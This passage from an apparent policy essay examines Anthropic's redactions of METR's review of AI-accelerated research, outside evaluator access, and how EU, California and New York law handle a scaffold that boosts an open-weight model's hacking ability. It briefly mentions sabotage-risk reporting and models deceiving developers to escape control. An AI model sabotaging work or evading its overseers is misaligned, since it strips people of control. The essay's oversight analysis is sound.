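The evidence was ambiguous, so even a trusted summary loses more than it would have if the evidence had pointed clearly one way. A second group of experts might well have reached a different conclusion, but outsiders can't now assess the evidence themselves. METR did include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

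Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and one of its co-founders, defended the redactions in the statement ETV Bharat carried. He accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He called the decision a trade-off and said he thought Anthropic had made the right call, though the company was still assessing the pros and cons.

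His argument is strong. If a few techniques explain much of the speed-up, publishing them could give it to every competitor, and a report meant to warn people about fast progress would have made progress faster. But commercial and safety concerns justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have hidden as much if it had cared only about safety, or only about its competitors.

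The argument also applies only to publication. A roadmap is dangerous in the hands of rivals, but Anthropic could give the full report to a government body or to a second group of evaluators under the same duty of confidence. Zvi suggests that Congress should want to read it, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to obtain it by subpoena. Private notice of this kind would restore some of the checking that was lost when the public version gave results without a method, though more readers would make a leak more likely.

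Under a different arrangement with Anthropic, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its March review of the report described the redactions made for the public version. This arrangement let an outside organization read text that the review's readers couldn't see.

An unredacted document can also leave out a great deal, and readers may not notice because no redaction marks the gap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February risk report, states that there were no specific redactions for METR to comment on. Yet the risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

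Later terms look more favourable to outsiders. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October six METR employees received hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their assessments without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions for information such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. McCandlish described this arrangement as separate from the assessment of research speed. How much it helps outsiders will depend on whether the redactions can cover the causes of a speed-up, the kind of information Anthropic most wanted to protect.

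### What the law requires

Suppose the student's scaffold is now public, and the open-weight model is much better at hacking than its developer believed at release. European and American rules put most of the duties on the developer and treat the discovery quite differently from harm that results from it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to continually assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a jump in a test score does not count. The discovery of a better scaffold is instead relevant to the duty to keep assessing risk. Developers who sign the code of practice promise to update their reports if something materially undermines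 their reasons for considering the model safe. A scaffold that triples the model's hacking score seems a clear example, but developers can respond only if they learn about it.

A student who builds a better scaffold would probably have no obligations to the EU's AI Office. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Building a scaffold uses no training compute, so a threshold meant to identify important changes to models doesn't cover better scaffolds.

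California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The developer of a smaller open-weight model may not be covered. Covered developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If someone else writes a better scaffold for an existing model, the developer has released nothing, so this duty doesn't obviously apply.

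SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. Discovering a latent ability is not a reportable incident. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the student could do so, but only after something had gone wrong.

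The developer's own safety policy may fill part of the gap. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and when they will revise the framework. If the framework promises a new assessment after a major advance in elicitation, the student's discovery triggers one, but the law itself doesn't require an assessment after such an advance.

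New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows the Californian law, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for developers to report a safety incident. This helps once an incident has happened, but it doesn't make a newly discovered capability count as an incident.

SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets or security-sensitive details from the documents the law requires it to publish. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. METR's assessment was voluntary and not one of those documents, so the rule doesn't seem to cover Anthropic's redactions.

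The existing duties also do not cover most of what a government would need to know about agents that improve AI systems inside a company. In October 2026, Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting, from frontier labs to leading hardware vendors, on how much of AI research is automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a company can write such a summary without giving any of these three figures. A company could therefore use a scaffold that doubled its research agents' productivity for months without having a safety incident, releasing a new model or reporting any figure to outsiders.
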